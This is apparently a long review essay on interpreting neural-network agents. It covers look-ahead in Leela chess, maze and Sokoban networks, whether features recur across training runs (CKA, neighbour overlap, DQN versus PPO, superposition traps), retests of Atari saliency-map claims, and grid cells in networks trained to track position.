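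Jenner and colleagues left out puzzles that Leela gets wrong. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined a group of these. They applied the network's output stage to each layer in turn to see which move it would choose. In many puzzles, a middle layer favored the correct move but the final layer chose another. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, using criteria otherwise similar to those of Jenner and colleagues, and repeated the three main tests for look-ahead. All three gave patterns similar to those in solved puzzles, though the interventions had somewhat smaller effects.

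Most of the forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice, and the late layers increasingly favor safe moves. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network against this preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. So the claim that Leela represents future moves and uses them extends to these puzzles, but the claim that it plays the move its look-ahead supports is wrong in all of them. An explanation that predicts Leela's moves must also include the other influences on its output.

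The researchers selected these puzzles because some layer had found the solution, so the result doesn't show whether look-ahead also works on puzzles where no layer finds it. All three studies concern Leela's policy network. Whether other chess networks look ahead in the same way remains open.

### A maze network that fills dead ends

Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, compared a network's answers with those of a known algorithm. Their networks take an image of a whole maze and produce an image of the path through it, so they aren't agents. They were trained on mazes paired with the correct path.

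One of them, DT-Net, repeats the same block of layers as many times as the user chooses. It was trained only on 9×9 mazes, but with 3,000 repetitions it solved every test maze up to 99×99. Its method resembles dead-end filling, an algorithm that closes off any square with only one open neighbor, except the start and the end, and repeats this until only the path is left. The algorithm fails in mazes with loops because a loop has no dead end to start from.

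DT-Net also fails on mazes with loops, usually in exactly the same way as dead-end filling. On 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops, its output matched dead-end filling's 98.8% of the time. The shared mistakes are more informative than the shared correct answers, since any correct method would find the same path in a maze without loops.

However, every maze in training and in this comparison started in a dead end. When the start could have several open neighbors, DT-Net's accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, although dead-end filling solves such mazes easily. The explanation therefore holds for mazes with more than 100 times the area of those in training, but fails on mazes of the original size after this small change to the start.

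Knutson and colleagues then trained new networks on 9×9 mazes that included some loops. Even a few loops raised accuracy sharply over the whole range of test mazes. But as the number of loops in training increased, the networks became worse at extrapolating to larger mazes, and the researchers could no longer match their behavior to any algorithm. This result is in tension with the diversity hypothesis from the CoinRun study, which predicts that more varied training leads to more understandable features. It doesn't directly contradict the hypothesis, because a network could have understandable features and still combine them in a way nobody recognizes.

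### Why a mechanism can reach further than a goal

"Goes right" worked as an explanation of the CoinRun agent because the designers always put the coin at the right-hand end. The game's rules don't require this, so going right may not earn the reward in a new level. But in Sokoban, pushing a box to the right moves it one square to the right however the walls, boxes and targets are arranged. An extension kernel that copies an arrow one square to the right represents this rule.

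A convolutional network also applies each kernel at every square, so it doesn't have to learn separately how boxes move in each part of the board. On a larger board, it applies the same kernel in more places. Dead-end filling is similarly local, because whether a square is a dead end depends only on its neighbors. Leela also reuses weights across squares, though it isn't convolutional. Jenner and colleagues found 78 components in it whose connections between squares follow the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook.

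Repeated local computation doesn't guarantee that a whole explanation will generalize. The maze agent's network is also convolutional, and it could still find its way through new mazes, but it often went to the corner instead of the cheese. In the Sokoban network, the strength of the kernels suited the distances on training boards, so the same computation faded on longer routes. This failure can be predicted from an explanation that includes kernel strength, but not from one that says only that the network extends paths square by square.

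Another Sokoban experiment more directly compares explaining behavior by a mechanism with explaining it by a goal. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the network usually takes the shortest route because it extends paths a few squares at a time and a short path normally connects a box to its target first, not because it prefers short routes. To test this, they wrote two unfinished paths into the network's state, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing two squares. The network completed both and chose the longer one, which arrived with a higher activation. When the longer path was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter one. A preference for short routes would explain only the second choice, while the mechanism explains both.

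If a mechanism's advantage comes from fixed rules, it should disappear when the rules change. Bush and colleagues showed examples of plans adapting when walls appeared or disappeared during a level, but this only changes the layout, and none of the Sokoban studies changed how boxes move. A version in which a pushed box slides until it hits something would test this. The extension kernels would still copy each arrow by one square, so without retraining, the network should plan turns at squares where the box can't stop.

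## Do separately trained agents learn the same features and circuits?

The path channels and extension kernels of the Sokoban network also appeared in four more training runs. If this kind of repetition were universal, researchers could explain one network in detail and expect the explanation to hold for every network trained in a similar way.

*Zoom In* (2020), an essay on image classifiers by Chris Olah and colleagues, set out the program of looking for features and circuits. The last of its three speculative claims, universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. Part of the evidence was that curve-detecting units appear in several well-known image classifiers with different architectures. If the claim is true, researchers could catalogue features in something like a periodic table and use it to study many networks. If it is mostly false, they would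 have to pick a few important networks and study each separately.

The word "analogous" doesn't specify how close the match must be. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda distinguish two forms of the hypothesis. The strong form holds that networks trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits. The weak form holds only that their solutions follow common principles, and that each network's particular solution is somewhat arbitrary. Researchers could apply an explanation of one network to the next if the strong form is true, but if only the weak form is true, the explanation just helps them know what kind of thing to look for, and they still have to analyze each network.

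### One family of algorithms, different choices

Chughtai and colleagues tested the hypothesis on small networks that learn group operations. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third, such as the numbers on a clock face with addition. The network receives two elements, a and b, and has to output their combination, ab. According to the paper, it does so in three steps:

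1. It turns each element into a matrix, ρ(a) or ρ(b), chosen so that multiplying matrices mirrors combining elements. Mathematicians call such an assignment a representation of the group.
2. It multiplies the two matrices, which gives ρ(ab).
3. It scores each candidate answer c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), the sum of the entries on the diagonal. The score is highest when c = ab.

On a clock with 113 hours, for example, the matrices can be rotations. The network maps the number a to a rotation by ka/113 of a full circle, where k is a whole number called the frequency. The score for c is then proportional to cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which peaks at the right answer. Any of the 56 different frequencies works, and using several at once widens the gap between the right answer's score and the others.

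The task therefore doesn't determine which frequencies a network should use. If two training runs each end up with a random five of the 56 frequencies, the probability that they have none in common is about 61%. Someone comparing the two networks' features would usually find no match, even though both networks use the same algorithm.

Chughtai and colleagues found much the same in networks trained on several groups. Their three steps described the whole family of solutions, but the networks varied arbitrarily in which representations they used and the order in which they learned them. This supports the weak form and counts against the strong one. Even the three-step description is disputed. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Dashiell Stander and colleagues reverse-engineered networks trained to combine permutations and found circuits built on the group's subgroups, which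 they present as a different algorithm for the same problem.

The Sokoban results also fit the weak form better, because not all the retrained networks showed competition between directions. Mathematicians can list the representations a group can have, so it was possible to identify the ones the networks could learn. No such list exists for Sokoban or CoinRun.

### Measuring how alike two networks are

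When researchers have no list of possible solutions, they usually compare how two networks represent the same inputs. They check whether inputs with similar representations in one network also have similar representations in the other. They don't match units by number because the numbering is arbitrary.

The most common measure is linear centered kernel alignment, or CKA. For network A, let K_A be the table whose entry in row i and column j is the inner product of the network's activations on inputs i and j, after subtracting the average activation. Then

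CKA(A, B) = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖)

where ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ multiplies corresponding entries of the two tables and adds up the results, and ‖K_A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

As a small example, take four situations in a maze. The goal is near or far, and the agent should turn left or right. Network A has one unit, which encodes the distance. Network B has one unit, which encodes the turn, and network C has a unit for each:

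| Situation | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near, turn left | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) |
| Near, turn right | 1 | −1 | (1, −1) |
| Far, turn left | −1 | 1 | (−1, 1) |
| Far, turn right | −1 | −1 | (−1, −1) |

A and B score 0, while A and C score 16/(4 × √32), or about 0.71. Renumbering the units or multiplying all of a network's activations by −2 doesn't change the scores, which is desirable when comparing separately trained networks.

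But 0.71 means little without knowing what unrelated networks would score. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give a formula for this. If the inputs of one network are shuffled, so that any remaining resemblance is a coincidence, the average score is

√(PR_A × PR_B) / (m − 1)

where m is the number of inputs and PR, the participation ratio, measures how many dimensions the network effectively uses. PR is 1 for networks A and B and 2 for network C. The chance level for A and C is therefore √2/3, or 0.47. For two networks that each use two dimensions, as C does, it is 0.67. If the second of these shares one of C's two features but has something else in place of the other, the two score 0.5, which is below chance.

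With a thousand inputs, the chance level is much lower, but it still rises with the number of dimensions. So larger networks can appear more alike just because they use more dimensions.

CKA can also make networks look more different than they are. If training triples the activations of the distance unit in network C and the next layer divides them by three, the outputs stay the same, but the CKA between the old and new versions is only 0.78.

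A second measure, nearest-neighbor overlap, is less sensitive to such stretching because it depends only on the order of the distances between inputs. For each input, one finds the k most similar other inputs according to each network and calculates the fraction that the two lists share. In a test set of m inputs, the overlap expected by chance is k/(m − 1) for any pair of networks. Raw overlap depends on the size of the test set, because an input's nearest neighbors are closer to it in a larger set, and two networks must match in finer detail to pick the same ones. When Shi and colleagues compared vision models with language models on images and their captions, using k = 10, the median overlap fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384, but rose from about 2 times to about 14 times the chance level.

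### Do larger networks converge?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, they converge on a common representation of the world, even if some learn from images and others from text. As evidence, they reported that the neighbor overlap between vision and language models grows with the models' capability.

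In 2026, Fabian Gröger and colleagues corrected such scores for chance. The growth in neighbor overlap survived, but the growth in CKA largely disappeared, so they concluded that only local neighborhoods converge. *From Plato to Aristotle* argues that this disappearance could come from what they corrected, which was the highest score over all pairs of layers. The correction then depends mostly on the layers with the highest chance level, and in some model families that level rises with size at least as fast as the score itself. The table shows how strongly CKA with vision models correlates with the size of the language model:

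| Language models | Before correction | After correcting the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The LLaMA-1 trend also reversed, to −0.88, when the researchers corrected each pair of layers before taking the highest score. When they compared fixed layers instead, the corrected trend kept its sign in all four families. Two of the families have only three model sizes each, so neither version of the trend is well established. It remains unclear whether large models converge in their overall geometry.

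This kind of convergence would still be weaker than universality, because two networks can agree on which inputs are similar but compute that similarity in different ways. Similarly, the networks with no frequencies in common agreed on every answer.

Studies of individual features have found only partial agreement. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) compared models trained from five random seeds and found that only 1–5% of neurons had counterparts in the other models that consistently responded to the same text. A feature may not correspond to a single neuron, so later work mostly uses sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct the first network's activations by combining a few entries from a large dictionary of candidate features.

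However, sparse autoencoders trained from different seeds learn dictionaries that only partly overlap, according to work by Paulo and Belrose that Shi and colleagues cite. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that the entries that rarely match across seeds are concentrated in certain subspaces, and that these subspaces recur. Different runs seem to describe the same part of the activations with different sets of directions. A claim that a particular direction is a feature may therefore fail on another run, even though a claim about the subspace would hold.

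Shi and colleagues trained pairs of linear autoencoders, networks that compress their input and reconstruct it, and tested whether the two runs in each pair agreed on the distances between inputs. With ordinary gradient descent, 0 of 48 pairs agreed at any finite sample size. With weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, pairs agreed reliably with 4,096 or more samples. Under both procedures, the runs learned the same subspace given enough data. In this simple model, the training procedure determines whether separate runs learn the same geometry, and more data can't replace weight decay.

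In real image classifiers trained without weight decay, all 96 pairs of runs agreed on nearest neighbors at the larger sample size, although the researchers had predicted that agreement would be unreliable.

### What value-based and policy-based agents treat as alike

Agents may also differ because of the algorithm used to train them. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, compared two standard algorithms, DQN and PPO. DQN learns to estimate the value of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. PPO adjusts the probabilities of actions directly and learns a value function only to help with training.

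They trained one network with each algorithm in a labyrinth modeled on a mouse experiment, where reaching the goal takes six successive choices between two paths. The networks had the same architecture apart from their output layers, received the same kind of image, and both solved the task. The researchers then measured how similar each network's activations were for two kinds of pairs of situations.

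In the first kind, the same action is best in both situations. In the second, the situations are equivalent up to relabeling. Formally, there is a map g of states and actions that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged:

P(s, a, s′) = P(g·s, g·a, g·s′) and r(s, a) = r(g·s, g·a)

where P is the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a. In a two-by-two grid with the goal in the top right corner, the two squares next to the goal are equivalent in this sense, although the agent has to go up from one and right from the other.

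The DQN network represented equivalent situations as similar, and situations with the same best action much less so. The PPO network represented situations with the same best action as similar, and equivalent situations much less so. In the small example above, the DQN network resembled network A and the PPO network resembled network B. Only 5% of the pairs with the same best action are also equivalent, so equivalence can't explain why the PPO network groups situations by action. But 62% of the equivalent pairs have the same best action, which accounts for the DQN network's slight tendency to group situations by action.

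DQN and PPO also differ in where their data come from. DQN learns from a store of past experience, much of it collected by earlier versions of the policy, whereas PPO learns only from the current policy's experience. To separate the effect of the data source from that of the learning objective, Halvagal and colleagues added a third algorithm, a deep version of SARSA, which learns values like DQN but from the current policy's experience like PPO. If the data source explained the difference between DQN's and PPO's representations, SARSA's should resemble PPO's.

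They resembled DQN's. For this comparison, the researchers used a smaller labyrinth with four choices, retrained the other two algorithms on it, and gave SARSA extra reward for approaching the goal to help it learn. The result is good evidence that the objective matters more than the source of the data, but it doesn't rule out PPO's other peculiarities, such as its several passes over each batch of experience. It is also unclear how much the pattern varies from seed to seed, because only one network is described for each algorithm in the main experiment.

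It is also somewhat unclear what DQN learned. Halvagal and colleagues point out that equivalent situations in this labyrinth also have equal value. The explanation that the DQN network represents the task's symmetries therefore fits about as well as the explanation that it represents how much reward is to come. A labyrinth where some situations have equal value but are not equivalent would distinguish the two explanations.

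The pattern only partly carried over to other tasks. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the researchers compared mirror-image situations instead of exactly equivalent ones. Only DQN represented mirrored situations as more similar than random pairs, which fits the labyrinth result. But both algorithms strongly grouped situations by action, so the finding that DQN doesn't organize its representations by action did not hold there. In the video game Pong, DQN represented mirrored situations as only slightly more similar than random pairs, and PPO grouped situations by action only in its late layers.

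This matters for the CoinRun and maze explanations because those agents all learned by actor-critic methods, which train a policy directly, as PPO does. There is now a specific reason to expect a value-based agent's features to be organized differently, even when it plays the same levels equally well. Nobody has repeated the CoinRun or maze studies with a value-based agent.

### Runs that settle on different features for good

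Agents trained with the same algorithm, network and task may still learn different features, because an agent's choices determine which data it learns from. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a small task where this happens. The effect relies on superposition, a network's ability to store more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This overlap causes interference, meaning that activating one feature disturbs the reading of another.

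In the task, an agent chooses between two branches, S and E. Two of three features then become active, and the agent has to reproduce their values from a code with only two dimensions. After S the active pair is 1 and 3 or 2 and 3. After E it is 1 and 3 or 1 and 2. If the agent chooses E with probability p, the best code minimizes

L = p·g₁₂ + g₁₃ + (1 − p)·g₂₃

where g₁₂ is the squared overlap between the directions of features 1 and 2, and so on.

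An agent that always chooses S never sees features 1 and 2 together, so the best code for its data stores them in the same direction. This code causes no errors after S but confuses the two features after E. Suppose the reward for E is 0.5 higher than for S before errors are subtracted. With the code learned on S, the agent gets a reward of 0 from S and −0.5 from E, so avoiding E is the better choice. If it chose E consistently and relearned its code, it would get 0.5.

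Shi and colleagues prove that agents whose initial probability of choosing E is below a tipping point end up always choosing S, and those that start above it end up always choosing E, even if each agent's code is the best possible for its data at every moment. With an advantage of 0.5, the tipping point is about p = 0.44.

*From Plato to Aristotle* derives the probability that two independent training runs end with the same overlaps between features. That probability is q² + (1 − q)², where q is the probability that a run starts below the tipping point. For starting values spread evenly between 0 and 1, it is about 51%. Longer training doesn't raise the probability, because each run settles further into its own solution.

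The proof concerns an idealized learner, but the researchers also used PPO to train neural networks with a two-dimensional bottleneck. Agents initialized toward different actions developed different patterns of interference and ended with different policies. Giving agents access to the training states they had neglected reduced interference and improved their returns. In the idealized task, if E's advantage is above 7/16, replaying enough experience from E makes every run that starts with some chance of choosing E end up at E, so these runs all share the same overlaps.

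The researchers built the task to contain a trap and set the agents' initial preferences themselves, so the experiments don't show how often ordinary differences in seed have this effect. But they do show that a feature can depend on what the agent happened to do early on. Someone who studied only agents that settled on S might report that features 1 and 2 share a direction in this task, which would be true of every network in the sample but not of the agents that settled on E.

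### Comparisons of Atari agents

Such, Madhavan and colleagues had already compared agents across algorithms in 2018, in *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They released agents trained with seven algorithms on 55 Atari games, mostly with at least three training runs each, and kept the architecture as constant as they could. Five of the algorithms train by gradients, and the other two are evolutionary, meaning they make random changes to the weights and keep what works.

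The first layers of gradient-based and evolutionary agents differed visibly. Gradient-based agents sometimes learned filters that resemble edge detectors, though never as crisp as those in image classifiers. The filters of evolutionary agents were less regular. The input consists of the four most recent frames, and gradient-based agents gave the current frame more weight than the earlier ones, while evolutionary agents did not.

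In Seaquest, where the player commands a submarine, the researchers found a unit that detects submarines in an agent trained with Ape-X, a relative of DQN. They found no such unit in the evolutionary agents, whose activations seemed more spread out. This may be because the agents played differently, not because they were trained differently. The Ape-X agent reached parts of the game that the evolutionary agents didn't, so they had different things to detect. A better comparison would be with A2C, a gradient-based algorithm whose agents converged on the same mediocre strategy as the evolutionary ones. If A2C agents had a submarine detector, training would be a more likely explanation than play.

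Agents trained separately with the same algorithm can also differ in how well they play, but these differences are easy to misjudge. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained agents with three algorithms on five Atari games, using ten seeds for each combination, and recorded 100 games per agent. In some cases the agents differed from one another. In Space Invaders, for example, scores formed two clusters only when the researchers pooled the results of all ten agents.

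In other cases, most of the variation was within each agent. A2C agents playing Q\*bert tended to finish with either a low or a high score, and their mean of about 2,425 was among their least frequent scores. An explanation that fits this average would describe hardly any of their games. Small samples can also make identical agents look different. If two identical agents each score high in half their games and a researcher watches five games of each, there is about an 11% chance that one will have at least three more high scores than the other. The researcher might then attribute the difference to the training seed.

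Clary and colleagues measured scores, not features. Networks with equal scores can have different features, as the labyrinth shows, and chance may lead networks with the same features to score differently. Their practical lesson still applies to features, because researchers need to know how much measurements of a single network vary before they can say that two networks differ.

### Robot features that recur when the extractor is retrained

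The newest evidence of recurring features comes from robots. In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) studied seven policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. Three choose movements directly. The other four were also trained to predict how the scene will change, and some still make such predictions while acting.

The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on each policy's activations. To check that the features didn't depend on random initialization, they retrained the autoencoders for two policies, X-VLA and Cosmos, with five seeds on the same activations. Features with similar timing appeared each time. In X-VLA, the strongest features were mostly inactive until the robot began handling the object. In Cosmos, some of the strongest features were active early and others late.

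Mai and colleagues retrained only the feature extractor and used a single trained network for each policy, so this result is not evidence for universality. It supports the claim that these features reflect something in the network's activations, but it does not show whether a second X-VLA, trained from another seed, would have them. The evidence about the extractor is also limited, because the researchers showed only the five most stable features during one fixed attempt at a task and did not report how many of the others recurred.

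Other results in the study suggest that the extractor matters a great deal. In the main analysis, 94% of the dictionary entries for the predicted scenes of one policy, FastWAM, were never used. In a separate check on a single group of tasks, every entry in the corresponding dictionary was used.

The study also compares how many features are "predictive" in different policies, meaning that they give evidence about later states or actions. The researchers labeled a few hundred examples by hand and trained a classifier on them to sort the rest. On one benchmark, 53.2% of the features in LingBot-VA's stream of predicted scenes were predictive, compared with at most 1.2% in any part of the three direct policies. This difference fits the designs, since LingBot-VA predicts the next scene before it acts. On a second benchmark, LingBot-VA's share was 27.1%, so the proportion did not carry over, although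 the claim that this design produces more predictive features held on both.

A test of universality for robot policies would have to retrain the policy itself from several seeds and fit several extractors to each network. Researchers could then match features by whether they respond to the same camera images, because directions in separately trained networks aren't comparable. The match rate between extractors fitted to the same policy would be the baseline. If features from different policies matched about as often, the policy's training seed would make little difference to the features. A much lower rate would mean that each policy had learned some features of its own.

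## Which explanations of agents failed when they were retested?

A replication tests a claim again in the same setting, while an extension tests it in a new one, such as another game, network or training method. A failed replication suggests that the original finding was an accident or depended on an unreported detail. A failed extension means that the finding applies less widely than people assumed, though it may still be correct in the original setting. Moving the coin in CoinRun was an extension, since nobody disputed what Hilton and colleagues had measured in ordinary levels.

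Direct replications seem scarce in this field. Researchers more often apply a published method to a new agent, so when the results differ, it is hard to tell whether the original claim was wrong or the new agent is different. However, two well-known explanations have been thoroughly retested, and the results seriously weakened both.

### Saliency maps of Atari agents

A saliency map is an image that shows how strongly each part of the input affects a network's output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made such maps for agents that play games from the Atari 2600 console by blurring one small region of the screen at a time. If I is the current frame, A a blurred copy of it, and M a mask that is strongest at the chosen point and fades out around it, the altered frame is

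I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

The saliency of that point is

S = ½‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

where u lists the actor's raw scores for the available actions, before the network converts them to probabilities. A second map does the same for the critic's value estimate.

Suppose there are three actions with scores of 2, 1 and 0. If blurring a region lowers the first score to 1, the saliency is 0.5. If blurring raises all three scores by 1, the saliency is 1.5, but the agent's behavior doesn't change because the action probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. A bright region can therefore affect the scores without affecting what the agent does.

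Greydanus and colleagues used the maps to explain how strong agents play. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, and a tunnel through the wall lets the ball bounce around above it and hit many bricks. The critic's map lit up at the far left of the wall and stayed bright there for about 70 frames, and the researchers interpreted this as the agent entering a "tunneling mode". In Pong, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle but hardly highlighted the ball. They inferred that the agent had memorized a sequence of moves that beats this opponent, but they didn't test this by playing it against a different one. They also blurred only the current frame, and the network has a memory, which may already have contained information about where the ball was going.

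Greydanus and colleagues did run one test that could have failed. They added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen, which showed some agents the move an expert would make and other agents random values. The two groups played indistinguishably, but their maps differed clearly in all three games tested, with the hint pixels standing out for the agents that could use them. The method can thus find a cue that researchers have planted, but the tunnel map could not be checked in this way because nobody knew the right answer. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) point out in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that the hint-pixel test is the only case in which Greydanus and colleagues verified a map.

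### Testing claims by changing the game

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how other researchers had used saliency maps. Among 90 papers, they found 11 that made claims about agents based on these maps, 46 claims in total. In all 46, the researchers took the bright regions to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they went on to explain its behavior. Only three of the 46 claims came with any further experimental evidence.

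Some of the claims would be hard to test. In *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2018) trained an agent on Enduro, a racing game in which the player has to pass a set number of cars each day. When 13 cars remained, one of the agent's two salient regions moved from the road to the display that counts them down. They wrote that the agent "celebrates" in advance, but also that its driving didn't noticeably change, so it's unclear what observation could show that it wasn't celebrating.

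One of the three tested claims was that an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man had memorized its route. The researchers who made this claim put an extra pellet right beside the route, and the agent went past without eating it. This explanation also began with a saliency map, but it led to a prediction that an experiment could have disproved.

Atrey and colleagues proposed a standard form for claims about why an agent acts as it does, which names the salient objects, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and the behavior that results. They then tested three claims with Toybox, a version of the Atari games in which researchers can set the game's state directly. Researchers can move the bricks and redraw the screen to get a valid frame with a different layout, whereas blurring a frame produces an image that the game would never show.

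The claim that a Breakout agent had learned to recognize tunnels and aim at them failed when it was retested. If it were true, a tunnel should stay about equally salient when the whole wall moves sideways, but the tunnel became less salient when the bricks moved left and more salient when they moved right. Mirroring the bricks, ball and paddle together didn't produce a mirrored saliency map either, so the salience evidently depended on where the tunnel was.

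This was a failed extension, because Atrey and colleagues trained a new agent with a different algorithm and no memory. They also measured only the maps, not where the agent sent the ball. The agent may still aim at tunnels, but the bright spot is poor evidence that it does.

The second example comes from Amidar, a game in which the player covers the passages of a board while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's character, which is surprising because the score has no effect on the rules. But Amidar is deterministic, so an agent that repeats its moves will see the same score at the same point in every game and could use it to look up its next move. The hypothesis was that the agent uses the score as a guide and so follows similar paths in each game.

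The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways and left the rest of the game alone:

- They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number between 1 and 200 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They froze it at a number between 0 and 200.
- They started it at 3,000 and lowered it by 1 to 20 at every step.

All four changes to the game altered how much reward the agent collected, typically because it died early, but the salience of the score followed almost the same course as in the unaltered game. Both measures were averaged over 50 samples for each change, for the first 1,000 steps.

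Changing only the score disrupted this agent's play, so the saliency map correctly marked the score as important, but it showed almost nothing about how the score matters. Across three kinds of saliency map, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in salience never exceeded 0.29, or about 8% of the variation. The experiment also doesn't confirm that the agent uses the score to look up its moves, because unfamiliar numbers might disturb the network for other reasons. A sharper test would display the score from an earlier point on the route and check whether the agent makes the move that belongs at that point.

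The last claim was that the agent notices enemies when they come close, because nearby enemies seemed brighter on the maps. With the blurring method, ordinary play showed a weak tendency in this direction, with correlations between distance and salience of −0.19 to −0.32 for all five enemies. But when the researchers changed the enemies' positions, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, with no consistent direction. Something else that varies during the game, such as the agent's position on the board, probably produced the original pattern.

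Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can be used to explore an agent's behavior, but not to explain it. Their results come from one type of agent, which they say they chose arbitrarily because they wanted to demonstrate a method. The three cases show that convincing readings of a map can be wrong, but not how often they are.

### Do the maps reflect the network?

A saliency map could also mislead because of how it is made. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, compared five methods that make maps by altering the input image, using DQN agents for four games. In one test, they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, one layer at a time, starting from the output. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change considerably. The blurring method's maps changed relatively little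 when only the output layer was randomized, even though that layer affects the agent's choice most directly.

The problem was that the formula adds up the changes in all the actions' scores. When Huber and colleagues counted only the chosen action's score, the maps depended far more on the output layer.

In the other test, they hid the whole image and uncovered it 84 pixels at a time, starting with the pixels that the map ranked highest. If the ranking is good, the network's output for its original choice should recover quickly. They hid pixels with either black or random noise. They also measured two outputs, the estimated value of the situation and the advantage of the chosen action over the others. These are the average results for the Pac-Man agent, where higher is better:

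| Output and hidden pixels | Black patches | Blurring | SARFA | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value, black | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Value, noise | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Advantage, black | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.06 |
| Advantage, noise | −0.52 | −0.03 | −0.74 | −0.22 |

The first method covers patches of the screen in black, and SARFA is designed to pick out what matters for the chosen action. Both do very well when the test hides pixels with black, but worse than a random map when it hides them with noise. When the first method used gray patches instead of black, its value result with noise rose to 2.98, but its results with black fell to about the level of a random map. Scores vary widely between situations, so small differences in the table mean little, but the large ones show that a map partly reflects how the network reacts to one particular way of damaging the image.

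Saliency maps are still useful for noticing that an agent depends on something unexpected, such as the score in Amidar. Experiments can then test that dependence. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes the use of saliency maps on agents as mostly exploratory and proposes more systematic measurements.

Maier and colleagues are working on the lack of known correct answers against which to check attributions. They rebuilt the Atari console in software so that researchers can compute gradients through it, and their versions match a reference emulator exactly on 64 games. Because every step of the console's computation is known, researchers can compare an attribution with the true cause. So far they have demonstrated this only for the path from the joystick to the screen, and they haven't yet benchmarked any attribution maps of agents.

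The idea comes from neuroscience. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard methods for studying brains to the MOS 6502, a microprocessor whose design is fully known. The methods produced results that looked meaningful but didn't reveal how the chip works.

### Grid cells in networks that track position

The other retested explanation is about grid cells, mammalian neurons that fire when the animal is at any of many points that form a triangular lattice across the floor. One theory is that grid cells serve path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. Researchers tested this by training networks to report a simulated animal's position from its velocity. These networks don't choose actions, so they aren't agents in the sense used so far, but the claim was about which features navigation leads a network to learn.

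*Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (Cueva and Wei, 2018) reported grid-like patterns in networks trained to track position from movement, a task called path integration. In the same year, Andrea Banino and colleagues wrote in *Nature* that such patterns "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". If that is right, almost any network that learns the task should have them.

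Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks to track an animal's position, varying the architecture, the training settings and the form in which the network reported the position. Most networks learned to locate the animal to within 10 cm in an arena 2.2 m across. The researchers counted a network as possibly having grid cells if even one of its units passed a threshold for hexagonal symmetry. Few networks met this criterion, even though the search concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grid cells before.

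The form of the output mattered most. Grid cells didn't develop in networks trained to output coordinates, or in networks whose output units each responded around one place in the shape of a Gaussian bump. They appeared when each output unit was active near its place and suppressed in a ring around it, but they appeared regularly only with one formula for this response, the "difference of softmaxes". This formula scales a narrow bump and a wide bump so that each adds up to 1 over all the units, then subtracts the wide bump from the narrow one.

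A simplified version of their analysis shows why the ring matters. If the wide bump is twice as wide as the narrow one, the strength of each spatial frequency k in the output pattern is

f(k) = exp(−σ²k²/2) − exp(−2σ²k²)

where σ is the width of the narrow bump. This is zero at k = 0 and largest at k ≈ 0.96/σ, a wavelength of about 6.5σ. A single bump has only the first term, which is largest at k = 0, where nothing repeats. For σ = 12 cm, one of the best settings for producing grid cells, the wavelength is about 78 cm. So the target itself favors a repeating pattern, and whoever picks the width of the bump also picks the spacing of the grid. The spacing in the trained networks did grow with the width of the bump. Nearly every network had only one spacing, whereas an animal has several, each about 1.4 times the one before.

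### The case for the grid-cell theory

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, make a more limited claim than Banino's. They say hexagonal grids require two conditions, a suppressed ring around each output unit's place and internal units whose activity can't be negative. They trained three different architectures. All three learned square grids with wide bumps and no ring, irregular patterns with the ring, and hexagonal grids when the internal units' activity also couldn't be negative.

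According to their theory, this happens because all three networks need internal activity that a single layer of weights can efficiently turn into the required output. The best solutions combine the waves that are strongest in that output. They consider both conditions simple and biologically plausible, and report that their trained networks fit recordings from real neurons better than hand-designed models do.

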